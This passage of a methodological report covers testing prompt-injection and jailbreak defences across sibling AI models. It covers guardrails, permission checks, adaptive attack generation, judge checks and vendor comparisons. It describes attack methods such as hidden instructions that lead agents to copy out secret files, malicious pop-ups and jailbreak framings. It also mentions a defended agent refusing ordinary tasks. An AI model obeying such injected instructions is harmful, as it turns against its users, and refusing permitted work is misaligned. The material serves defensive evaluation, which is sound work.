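Guardrails raised the accuracy of all six models, with gains ranging from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Safety instructions in the system prompt raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 5.5 points but barely changed that of the strongest models, which rose by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and fell by 0.3 for GPT-5.2 Pro. With guardrails, Opus 4.5 passed 30 of the 151 tasks it had failed without them and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed.

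Added instructions therefore helped a weaker model most in this benchmark, whereas Ding and colleagues' safety prompt helped the strongest model most. The difference probably comes from the kind of mistake the models made. DeepSeek often picked the wrong tool, which the stronger models rarely did, and plain guidance can correct that. Guidance can't supply the ability to spot a disguised threat. A team can't assume that a prompt will help a vendor's smaller model more or less than its larger one without considering what the smaller model gets wrong.

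There are reasons to discount the guardrail results somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the test scenarios, ran the guardrails and judged the outcomes, so the guardrails may have steered agents towards behaviour that the same model rates highly. Its judgements did match people's in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the three agent frameworks in the benchmark, though they built the guardrails in a competitor's framework. The guardrails also target clumsy tool use more than attacks. Only two of the six models, GPT-5.2 Pro and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, come from the same vendor (OpenAI), and they belong to different product lines.

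The results may have been consistent across the six models because the same model did the checking each time. A team that replaced Opus with Haiku in its agent but kept Sonnet for the guardrails would have good reason to expect a similar benefit. If it also moved the guardrails to Haiku, it would be in the same position as the team that moved its detection prompt to GPT-4.1-nano.

### Filters and permission checks

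Defences that use fixed rules avoid that problem because they contain no model. An output filter, for example, can block any outgoing message in which it finds a password, whichever model wrote the message. In one experiment with 15,000 attacks, an output filter stopped every leak, which would put the true leak rate below about 0.02% if the attacks were independent. However, such a filter only catches the secrets and disguises its developers thought of, and a more capable model from the same vendor may be better at rewording or encoding a secret when an attacker asks it to.

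Permission checks work on actions instead of text. Leong built one that requires a signed, limited permission for each deletion and checks it outside the model. With a forged record in memory, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the forbidden deletion in 99% to 100% of trials, and the check stopped every attempt. In a fuller test with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system rejected all 750 forged or altered records before any model saw them. Agents tried 83 times to delete something outside their permission, and none of these attempts removed a file. Leong points out that the design guarantees these results, so the test shows that the software works but doesn't estimate how well it would resist a determined attacker.

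A permission check doesn't stop an attack that uses only actions the permission allows. When an agent already held a valid permission to delete files in a folder, and the instruction came from a trusted program that had passed on an attacker's text, the agent deleted files in that folder in 31 of 42 trials. For actions within the permission, the outcome depends on the model, and sibling models can differ as much as they would with no check. A tighter permission makes the choice of sibling matter less but may also stop legitimate work. In another of Leong's tests, strict filtering by source cut attack success from 18.5% to zero but also blocked every harmless request for a privileged action that came from a user or a tool.

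### When system-level defences don't carry over

Some system-level defences have failed on every model tested. Nguyen and colleagues adapted two of them to their command-line agent. One, Progent, allows only the commands that the user's task seems to need. The other follows the idea behind CaMeL. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the system fixes a policy on where data may flow. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for 200 combinations of task and attack per model.

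| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style policy | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither defence measurably improved results on any model, and Sonnet 4.6 did clearly worse with Progent. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 71.5% to 25.5% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 54.0% to 17.0% on GPT-4o-mini. Nguyen and colleagues limit the conclusion to their own adaptations of the defences, because both were designed for agents with a fixed list of tools, while their agents can type any command.

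The scoring may account for part of this. The judge in these tests counts an attack as successful if the agent acts on the hidden instruction, even when the action fails. A permission check lets the agent try an action and then blocks it, so it could prevent real damage without lowering the attack success rate. By the same standard, Leong's permission check would have looked useless on all three GPT models, which kept trying to delete files they could not delete. A test of a system-level defence has to record both what the agent attempted and what happened to the files, money or data.

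A defence that runs outside the model can also work much better on one model than on another. MirrorGuard monitors an agent's screen and reasoning, and rewrites the reasoning when it detects a risk. On Ding and colleagues' 50 tasks, it cut the failure rate of one open-source agent, EvoCUA-8B, from 100% to 24%, but that of another developer's open-source agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, only from 96% to 70%. The agent still has to act on the rewritten reasoning, and EvoCUA apparently did so far more reliably. Part of EvoCUA's improvement came from refusing too much, as the protected agent also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks. MirrorGuard can't run on Claude models because Anthropic doesn't let outsiders replace their reasoning.

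It is useful to separate defences that need the agent's model to do something from those that don't. A fixed rule that blocks an outgoing message works the same for Haiku and Opus, but a guardrail that sends the model an explanation of its mistake and a request for a better plan works only if the model can produce that plan.

Weaknesses outside the model carry over as well. PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, that succeeded with both Haiku and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR of the 13 models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, but the attack still worked because the weakness was in the product around the model. One success on each model doesn't show that the attack works equally often on both, and Opus may well take more attempts. But a customer who upgraded from Haiku to Opus for safety would still have been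 vulnerable, and only a change to Cowork itself could fix the weakness for both models.

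## How to design a test of whether a defence carries over

A small team can test whether a defence carries over between sibling models with a few thousand agent runs, which needn't cost much. Nguyen and colleagues spent about $135 on commercial models for an early version of their benchmark with 38,637 attack runs. That sum excludes GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and about half of the runs used open-weight models on the researchers' own hardware. The difficult part is arranging the runs so that only the model or the defence can explain a difference between two results.

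### 1. State the claim

The team should first write down what it wants to show, because each claim needs different data:

- "The two models fail about equally often" needs one attack success rate (ASR) per model, with the defence in place.
- "They fail in the same places" needs each model's result on every scenario.
- "The defence helps both equally" needs every model tested with and without the defence.

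The claim should also contain a number and a unit, as in "the prompt removes at least half of the successful attacks on every tier", because "the prompt works on every tier" is too vague to test.

### 2. Choose the models

To support a claim about vendors, a test needs at least three model tiers from the same generation from each of several vendors. Testing only one vendor can't show whether its models resemble each other more than they resemble other vendors' models. The test should also include an older model from one of the tiers, to separate the effect of age from that of size.

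In *Método Reprodutível para Avaliar a Resiliência de Agentes LLM a Ataques*, Silva, Messias and colleagues asked Claude agents to summarise a public tender whose attachment told the agent to find a secret file and copy it out. Haiku 4.5 leaked the secret in 42.0% of 300 runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 61.7% and Opus 4.8 in none. Opus 4.8 was both the largest and the newest of the three, so either its size or its recency could explain why it did not leak the secret. Testing the older Opus 4.5 as well would have helped to separate the two explanations.

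As of the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 meet the requirement, and so do Google's Gemini 4 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has only two tiers, so the team would have to use GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna for as long as OpenAI offers them. These are older than the other vendors' models, which weakens comparisons between vendors but not within OpenAI. A team that only cares about one vendor can test just that vendor's models.

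### 3. Run every model with and without the defence

The team should test each model on the same scenarios in all four combinations of with or without the defence and with or without an attack. If a scenario fails to run on one model, the team should rerun it or drop it for every model.

Defences that only stop a run, such as detectors, can be tested with fewer runs. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defences for web agents against pop-ups with harmless-looking text and a malicious link behind the button. They recorded each agent without a defence, then worked out where each detector would have stopped it. The same recordings can be used for every detector, and the defended and undefended results can't differ by chance. This method doesn't work for a defensive prompt, which can change the agent's behaviour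 from the first step, so they ran the agents again to test prompts.

### 4. Keep everything else the same

All models need the same harness, tools, system prompt, reasoning setting and step limit, and a spending limit high enough that no run reaches it. If one tier lacks a reasoning setting that the others have, the team can run the others with and without it.

Whether a defence works can depend on the harness. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B in two harnesses, one that showed it only screenshots and one that also gave it a list of the page's buttons and fields. One defence gives the agent four worked examples of reasoning about suspicious content. Against fixed attacks, it cut the attack success rate from 92.0% to 36.9% in the first harness, but in the second the rate was 89.3% without the defence and 90.9% with it. A team that tested a different sibling model in each harness would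 probably have attributed the difference to the models.

An ordinary system prompt can also change how often attacks succeed. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give models personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted, and left the attacks unchanged. One jailbreak's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to as much as 58%, while another's on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. These were jailbreaks on older open-weight models, so the effect on prompt injection may be smaller, but it is easy to use the same system prompt, word for word, for every model.

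The team should record the dated version of each model, the dates of the runs, the serving route and any safeguards on the endpoint. Nguyen and colleagues list a dated version for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only "latest" for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so anyone repeating their test may get a different model under the same name. When they changed only the serving route, the attack success rate changed by 2.5 points. That could be chance, but some comparisons between models from the same vendor depend on smaller differences. Running the models and conditions in mixed order also helps, because an unannounced update then affects all of them and not just those run last.

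Failed runs need checking too. Of the 41,824 attack runs in the final version of the benchmark, 972 have no recorded call to a model. An agent that never starts can't obey an attacker, so counting such runs as resisted attacks makes a model or defence look better than it is.

### 5. Use two sets of attacks

A team needs two sets of attacks: a common set, with the same attack texts for every model, and an adapted set, with attacks tuned separately to each model, both with and without the defence. Attacks tuned on only one model tend to make the vendor's other models look safer than they are. The search for attacks keeps whatever worked on the original model, including texts that exploit a quirk of that model or worked once by luck. Many of those texts will fail on another model, even if an attacker who put the same effort into that model would do just as well.

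Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that attacks tuned on small open-weight models didn't carry over to GPT-5. When they tuned attacks on GPT-5, about 5% succeeded, and at least one of four independent attempts worked in about 30% of cases. A team that tried only the attacks tuned on the small models would have thought GPT-5 safer than it was. The small models and GPT-5 come from different vendors, so attacks may carry over better between models from the same vendor.

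Testing with old attacks can make a newer model look more secure than it is. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the newer of two successive versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Red-teamers then wrote attacks for the newer version, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest old attack. They developed the new attacks on some user tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% isn't just a result of tuning to particular tasks.

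Adapting the attack to the defence also matters. In one of Zhang and colleagues' harnesses, fixed attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time against SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots, but adapted attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports similar failures across 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

**Building the common attack set.** The models used to find the attacks can determine how the tested models rank. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that attacks that had worked on GPT-5, the most robust model, also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those from DeepSeek-R1. Attacks taken from a weak model will therefore make strong models look more robust than they are, and attacks taken only from the strongest model will hide much of its advantage.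 A fair compromise is to collect equal numbers of attacks from every model, label each attack with its source, and compare any two models only on attacks found on a third.

Testers should also check how downloaded attacks were selected. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks from their competition that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. If a team used them to compare Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.5, both would appear almost perfectly safe, because the organisers had selected attacks that failed on the closed models.

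Zhang and colleagues' method for building the adapted set is simple enough to copy. A language model gets a description of the defence and up to ten tries at each page, and after each failure it rewrites the pop-up using the defence's feedback. It stops at the first success, and the researchers then run the chosen page three more times. Only these fresh runs count towards the result, because the first success is often luck. Every model should get the same number of tries, both with and without the defence.

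The team should use the same attacker against every model, and that attacker shouldn't be one of the models under test. Silva and colleagues used Opus 4.8 to write the attacks, and they warn that its perfect score as a target may partly reflect its blind spot as an attacker. Hofer and colleagues found that stronger attacker models write better injections but that safety-trained ones sometimes refuse to write any, so the team should count the attacker's refusals before treating a low ASR as evidence that the defence works.

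### 6. Separate resistance from incapacity

A model that can't carry out the attacker's instructions will look robust. AgentDojo, the benchmark that Hofer and colleagues used, checks for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request from the user. If the small model can't send a file when its user asks, the fact that it doesn't send one when an attacker asks isn't evidence that it is secure. The team can report the attack success rate (ASR) over all scenarios and again over only those in which every model can do the attacker's task. This check also exposes broken scenarios, which is useful because CAISI found several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios.

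It also helps to record how far each attack got, because an attack can partly work even when the ASR is zero. Zhang and colleagues log whether the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it, and did the final damage. In Silva and colleagues' test, Opus 4.8 had an ASR of zero because it never revealed the secret file's contents, but it went looking for the file in 22 of 300 runs.

When Zhang and colleagues reused their attack pages on two other models in the screenshot harness, the attacks succeeded 92.2% of the time on Google's Gemma 4 12B and 83.9% on Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B. Most of the gap came from one pop-up, where Muse usually pressed a key instead of clicking the button. Muse may have been bad at clicking, in which case a better harness could remove its apparent advantage.

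The runs without an attack show how much the defence disrupts legitimate use. They should include harmless content that resembles an attack. Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their own attack pages, and the attacks' success rate fell from 87.0% to zero in the harness with the list of page elements. But the detector then raised an alarm on 76.7% of legitimate pop-ups, up from 1.1%. Tests on ordinary pages with nothing suspicious might have missed this problem.

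### 7. Check the judge

Where possible, a program should determine whether an attack worked by checking for its effects, such as whether the agent sent an email. Silva and colleagues planted a unique string in the secret file and counted a leak only if that exact string appeared in the agent's answer. This method is objective and easy to run, but it misses secrets that the agent encodes or paraphrases.

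If a language model has to judge the runs, people should label a sample from every model, with and without the defence, without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict. Nguyen and colleagues had people label 219 runs. They chose 119 at random and 100 from cases where three judges had disagreed, because those cases reveal most about the judges' mistakes. A team that samples this way has to weight the two groups when it estimates the overall error rate.

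The judge may also favour models from its own vendor. Compared with judges from two other vendors, GPT-4o-mini was about 2.4 points more lenient towards GPT models than towards the rest. This matters most when comparing vendors. If the leniency is the same for every GPT tier, it cancels out in a comparison between them.

### 8. Repeat the runs and analyse by scenario

Each scenario needs several runs. CAISI found that the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The test also needs a variety of attack texts, because repeating the same few is not a substitute. Silva and colleagues ran ten attack texts 30 times each and treated the 300 runs per model as independent, which made Sonnet's higher leak rate look certain (a p-value of about two in a million). But three of the ten texts account for about 90% of the 19.7-point gap. If we treat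 each text as one unit, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 39 points.

The team should fix its margins before the first run and then calculate one score per scenario.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has written a defensive prompt for an email agent, and it cut successful attacks by about 80% on last year's model. The vendor now sells a new generation in three tiers, called Small, Medium and Large. The team decides in advance that the prompt "carries over" to a tier if it cuts successful attacks by at least half. On each tier, the team runs 60 scenarios ten times each, with and without the prompt, for both attack sets. That comes to 7,200 runs, plus up to 3,600 tries to adapt the attacks.

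For each scenario, the team calculates

$$\text{score} = \text{ASR with prompt} - \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{ASR without prompt}$$

The average score is negative if the prompt removes more than half of the successful attacks and positive if it removes less. Its 90% interval is

$$\text{average score} \pm 1.67 \times \frac{SD}{\sqrt{60}}$$

where $SD$ is the standard deviation of the 60 scores. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

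| Tier | Attacks | ASR without prompt | ASR with prompt | Share removed | Average score | SD of scores | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Common | 30.0% | 24.0% | 20% | 9.0 | 20 | 4.7 to 13.3 |
| Small | Adapted | 62.0% | 55.0% | 11% | 24.0 | 25 | 18.6 to 29.4 |
| Medium | Common | 20.0% | 5.0% | 75% | −5.0 | 12 | −7.6 to −2.4 |
| Medium | Adapted | 40.0% | 14.0% | 65% | −6.0 | 18 | −9.9 to −2.1 |
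| Large | Common | 2.0% | 0.8% | 58% | −0.2 | 3 | −0.8 to 0.5 |
| Large | Adapted | 6.0% | 2.5% | 58% | −0.5 | 7 | −2.0 to 1.0 |

The defence prompt carries over to Medium. Both intervals lie entirely below zero, and the prompt removes more than half of the successful attacks whether or not the attacker adapts. Adapted attacks still succeed 14% of the time, which may be too high for an agent that can send email.

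The defence does not carry over to Small, because both intervals lie entirely above zero. When the user asks for the attacker's task directly, Small completes it in 57 of the 60 scenarios, and the prompt hardly changes how many ordinary tasks it finishes. The defence probably fails because Small doesn't follow the prompt reliably. The team could try a different prompt, but limiting whom the agent can email would be safer.

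Whether the defence carries over to Large is undecided. The prompt seems to remove 58% of successful attacks, which is above the threshold, but both intervals include zero. With the common set, the result depends on 12 successful attacks without the prompt and 5 with it, from only five scenarios. Even if the prompt removed 75% of successful attacks, as it did on Medium, the team would need about 230 scenarios for an 80% chance of showing it. The team could instead look for scenarios where attacks on Large often succeed, provided it picks them using one batch of runs and measures the defence on another.

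The team may not need to settle the question. When both models use the prompt, Large has a lower ASR than Medium on both attack sets. That makes Large a reasonable choice for the agent if the price is acceptable, although the team can't attribute the difference in ASR to the prompt.

### What outsiders can't establish

This test can show that a vendor's models behave alike, but not that they do so because the vendor trained them in the same way. They could also behave alike because of similar capability, safeguards on the endpoint or training data that many vendors share. Models from different vendors can share weaknesses too. Dziemian and colleagues found that GPT and Claude models were both especially susceptible to attacks that use fake syntax and delimiters.

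Different results on two models don't prove that their training recipes differ, because the same training can work better on a larger model. Adding an older generation to the test helps separate age from size, but a vendor usually changes the data, architecture and safety training all at once between generations, so an outsider can't tell which change made the new model more robust.

A vendor could test whether a defence carries over by training a small and a large model with its usual prompt injection training, training another copy of each without it, and letting outside testers attack all four. If the training improved resistance by a similar proportion at both sizes, that would be direct evidence that the recipe carries over. The vendor wouldn't have to publish the recipe, and OpenAI has already released this kind of comparison, with before-and-after figures for o3 and o4-mini.

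A vendor could also help with smaller disclosures, such as which tiers it trained on the same injection examples, how much of this training each received, and whether it trained the small model on the large one's outputs. It could also publish each tier's results by scenario, so that outsiders could calculate how much the failures overlap.

### A shorter retest for a team that is switching models

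A team that only wants to replace one model with another doesn't need several vendors, an older generation or runs without the defence. It needs to know whether the new agent, with its defences in place, is worse than the old one by more than the team can accept. About a thousand runs on the new model are enough for a useful check:

1. Keep the harness, prompts and permissions the same, and record the new model's exact version.
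2. Pick 60 scenarios from the agent's real work, and run each once without an attack to check that the new model can still do the job (60 runs).
3. Run the saved attacks that worked on the old model three times per scenario (180 runs).
4. Let an automated attacker adapt its text to the new model, with up to ten tries per scenario (up to 600 runs).
5. Run the best attack for each scenario three more times and compare the result with the old model's under the same budget (180 runs).

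Adapting the attacks takes up most of the runs, and a busy team will want to skip it more than any other step. But testing with only the saved attacks will usually make the new model look more resistant than it is. If the team has no results from adapted attacks on the old model, it has to produce those too, which nearly doubles the work.

The team should count failures by scenario. If no attack works in any of the 60 scenarios, and they are a fair sample of the agent's work, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be about 5%. That may be good enough for an agent that answers questions about public documents. If the agent can move money, the team should limit what it can do before switching models.

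## How to word claims about a vendor

Test results lose detail as people pass them on, even when nobody lies. "Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5" becomes "Opus 5 is robust" on a slide, and then "Anthropic is robust" on a list of approved suppliers. A developer in another department reads the list and deploys Haiku 4.5 because it costs less, although its attack success rate on the same benchmark was 83.2%.

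Judging a vendor by one model can also count against the vendor. Someone who read that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of browser attempts might have rejected Anthropic altogether, although the rate for the cheaper Sonnet 5 was 0.93%. A result from one model doesn't show how much a vendor's models differ, so nobody can tell whether the vendor or the particular model explains it.

Published comparisons of companies often name one model for each. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic and GPT-5 for OpenAI, so it compares a mid-tier model with a flagship. This mismatch matters more for attack success rates (ASRs) than for company practices, such as whether a company pays for outside testing. But practices can also differ between tiers, because European rules let a vendor skip outside testing for some of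 its models.

### Four ways to score a vendor

Suppose two vendors each sell a large, a medium and a small model. Attacks succeed 1%, 1% and 10% of the time against vendor A's models, and 3% of the time against each of vendor B's. These numbers are invented, but some real gaps between tiers are larger than vendor A's.

| Summary | Vendor A | Vendor B | Safer vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship only | 1% | 3% | A |
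| Mean of the three tiers | 4% | 3% | B |
| Worst tier | 10% | 3% | B |
| Weighted by use, small model reads 10% of attacks | 1.9% | 3% | A |
| Weighted by use, small model reads 50% of attacks | 5.5% | 3% | B |

The flagship's rate is the right one for a buyer who will use only the flagship. It also gives an idea of what the vendor can achieve with serious effort, but it can't be used to estimate the small model's rate.

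The mean is the expected rate for someone who picks a tier at random, which hardly anyone does. It also depends on how many products the vendor sells. If A released two more models at 1%, its mean would fall to 2.8% and it would rank ahead of B, even though the small model would be as vulnerable as before.

The worst tier matters to an organisation that approves a vendor once and then lets its staff choose any model. But the worst measured rate tends to be too high, because it is the highest of several noisy measurements. If all three of B's models have a true attack success rate of 3% and a tester runs 200 independent attacks on each, the worst measured rate will average about 4%. This overestimate grows with the number of tiers. Missing figures can also make a vendor look better if readers ignore them, so an untested tier should count as unknown rather than be left out.

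To estimate how many breaches to expect, a team needs the rate weighted by its own use:

$$R = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the ASR for tier $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of malicious inputs that tier reads. For vendor A, the result exceeds 3% when the small model reads more than two ninths (about 22%) of the malicious inputs.

The weights are easy to get wrong. Suppose a team spends 80% of its budget on A's large model and 20% on the small one, which costs a tenth as much per token. Weighting by spending gives 2.8%, so A looks better than B. But the small model processes 71% of the tokens, so if attacks are spread evenly through the text, the true figure is 7.4%.

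When a vendor has only three or four tiers, there is rarely a good reason to summarise their results. Listing "1%, 1% and 10%" takes less space than explaining how the average was calculated.

### When a large model delegates to a small one

A team may think it has bought the flagship model when its agent does much of the reading with a cheaper one. Suppose vendor A's large model plans a research job and sends the small model to open web pages, one of which contains a hidden instruction to email a file to a stranger. If the small model can send email, the relevant rate is the small model's 10%, regardless of what the large model would have done with that page.

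If the small model can only report back, the attack has to get past both models. If the large model resists the instruction in the report as well as it resists others, the rate falls to 0.1% (10% of 1%), compared with 1% for the large model alone. If it acts on whatever the small model reports, the rate stays near 10%. The lower rate isn't safe to assume, because Ding and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 did harm more often when another model handed it a task in pieces.

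A claim about an agent that uses several models has to name each model, what it reads and which tools it can use. The weakest model that both reads untrusted text and can use a dangerous tool will often determine the agent's risk.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, launched a public ranking of safeguards in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) say they measure whether "a provider's defences and safety training" stop a model from complying with malicious requests, and they conclude that security varies greatly by company. The tests cover each company's flagship and the previous flagships of three of the four companies.

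The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as fictional framings and encoded text, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The attacks don't adapt to the model. Each carries requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive or cyber attacks. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these five domains. To save money, the researchers first tried every attack on 8 requests per domain and dropped those that failed on more than half.

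| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These results support strong statements about the four models, because chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 63 and none. But a model with no successes in 1,000 random attacks could still be vulnerable to about 0.3% of combinations, or some 300,000 of the more than 100 million that the techniques allow. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also warns that a clean result doesn't certify a model as secure.

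The counts of universal attacks for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. In a sample that people also labelled, the automated judges missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. If they missed the same share among the strongest attacks, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and not count as universal. Timm and colleagues don't think such errors change the ranking.

There is some evidence of a pattern by vendor, since the older flagships resembled the newer ones. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks, while Grok 4.3 had many. But Anthropic's two results may not be fully separate, because Fable 5 passes queries on some topics to Opus 4.8. How the two Grok models compare also depends on the domain. The expert attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many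 as Grok 4.3 or more. The claim "SpaceXAI improved its safeguards" would therefore be misleading unless it were limited to biology.

The results don't extend to the vendors' smaller models, since the researchers tested no Haiku, Luna or Flash model. They tested the flagships through the vendors' public services, which can add filters, and a smaller model may have different filters. Even Sol's perfect result might depend on the classifiers that OpenAI lists for Sol and Terra but not for Luna.

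FAR.AI's own argument is a reason to test the smaller models. According to the launch post, an attacker who is refused by one model will probably try others, so security depends heavily on the weakest frontier model within reach. The same attacker can also try a vendor's smaller models, perhaps without opening a new account. Testing flagships first is sensible for weapons, because a small model usually knows less that would help. It would make little sense for email agents, where the attacker needs only a forwarded message. These tests can't show how secure email agents are, because the models had no agent harness and the attacker was the user.

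### Four disclosures that cannot be ranked

Reports on prompt injection itself are no easier to combine into a ranking of vendors. VentureBeat compared what four vendors had published by late spring 2026:

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3 | Meta, Llama tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The model in tool use, coding, computer use and browsing | Connectors to outside services | No published injection test | Guardrails on AgentDojo's 97 tasks |
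| Attacks | Adaptive | Already known | None | From a public benchmark |
| Main figure | ASR of 31.5% in the browser, or 0.5% with safeguards | Robustness score of 0.963 | None | ASR cut from 17.6% to 1.75% |

OpenAI's 0.963 converts to a failure rate of 3.7%, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was about eight times as safe as Opus 4.8. OpenAI tested connectors with attacks it already knew, while Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack a browser agent, and either difference could account for the whole gap. Meta's 1.75% is for guardrails that a customer can put around a model, so it isn't a rate for a Meta model in a real product. Google's cell is blank, and the missing result could be very good or very bad.

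The choice of unit can also make a change within one vendor look small. OpenAI's score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

Anthropic published the highest attack success rate of the four vendors, but also the most evidence. A buyer who ranks vendors by their worst published number would penalise the company that tested the most settings. VentureBeat sensibly concludes that a setting without a published rate should count as untested. It advises buyers to ask every vendor for the attack success rate in each setting, with and without safeguards, and for a description of the attacker.

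Even Anthropic's lower figure, 0.5%, needs to be labelled with the product and date. It applies to Claude in Chrome and Cowork, two Anthropic products with safeguards that a company using Opus 4.8 through the API doesn't get. By July, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gave 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in the browser with safeguards, probably because the safeguards had changed. The claim "Opus 4.8 has an ASR of 0.5%" would therefore be wrong for many customers when published, and out of date for the rest two months later.

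OpenAI has since published further tests for GPT-5.6, but a ranking still requires running the same attacks on every vendor's models. Anthropic's results on the Gray Swan benchmark come closer to meeting that requirement, although there is uncertainty about filters on rival services.

### Relying on a sibling's assessment

Vendors sometimes apply one model's result to another. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons from the risk assessment of Fable 5, a model in the tier above. If Fable 5 can't give dangerous help with a task, a less capable model from the same vendor probably can't either.

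Anthropic was right not to do the same for prompt injection. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of browser attempts against Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5, and in 3.70% against Opus 5. Using the Mythos 5 figure for Opus 5 would have overstated the attack success rate by about eight times. That error would have been on the safe side, but nobody could have known that without testing Opus 5.

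The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for vendors to comply with the EU's AI Act, has formal rules for reuse. A vendor may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause that harm.
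- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
- It knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025. The vendor must also know the reference model well. The Code presumes this for a vendor's own models, so they are the natural candidates.

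In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, explains the rule using Anthropic's model tiers. If Anthropic trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar protections to the other two, it can focus most of its effort on Opus.

Under the exemption, the vendor need not bring in independent evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to the model after release, according to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the Code's text. Nor must the vendor publish summaries, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The exemption thus removes some of the evidence that outsiders would need to check whether the sibling models are alike.

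There is still a good case for reuse. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and qualified outside evaluators are scarce enough that it has an exception for vendors who can't find any. Repeating every test on three tiers could take evaluators away from the most capable model, where a mistake would do the most harm. For the four risks that the Code names (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), a model's capabilities usually limit the damage it can do. For example, a model that can't work out how to make a pathogen can't explain it to anyone, even if its safeguards fail completely.

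This reasoning does not hold for prompt injection, because forwarding an email takes very little skill. The harm depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to do. A less capable model can be easier to hijack than a larger one in the same family, as GPT-4.1-nano was, or harder, as GPT-5-Nano was. Ordinary prompt injection is also not among the Code's named risks, so a vendor can correctly call its small model "similarly safe or safer" on biological weapons while knowing nothing about how the model handles a stranger's email.

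The third condition is weak even for the risks it was written for, because it concerns only known differences, and a vendor that has never attacked its small model knows of few. The Code partly compensates by requiring a safety margin wide enough to allow for uncertainty, but the vendor chooses the margin.

Reuse also spreads mistakes. If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the vendor can no longer use it to justify skipping tests on other models. The vendor then has six months to find another reference model or complete the skipped tests.

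Most claims about vendors would be better if they followed the Code's rule for the word "model". The word usually covers many versions of a model, including some with different safeguards, but in a comparison between two models it means a single version of each.

### Overstated and supported claims

Each sentence on the left claims more than its evidence supports, and the right column gives a version that the same evidence does support. The fourth and fifth rows use invented cases.

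| Overstated | Supported |
|---|---|
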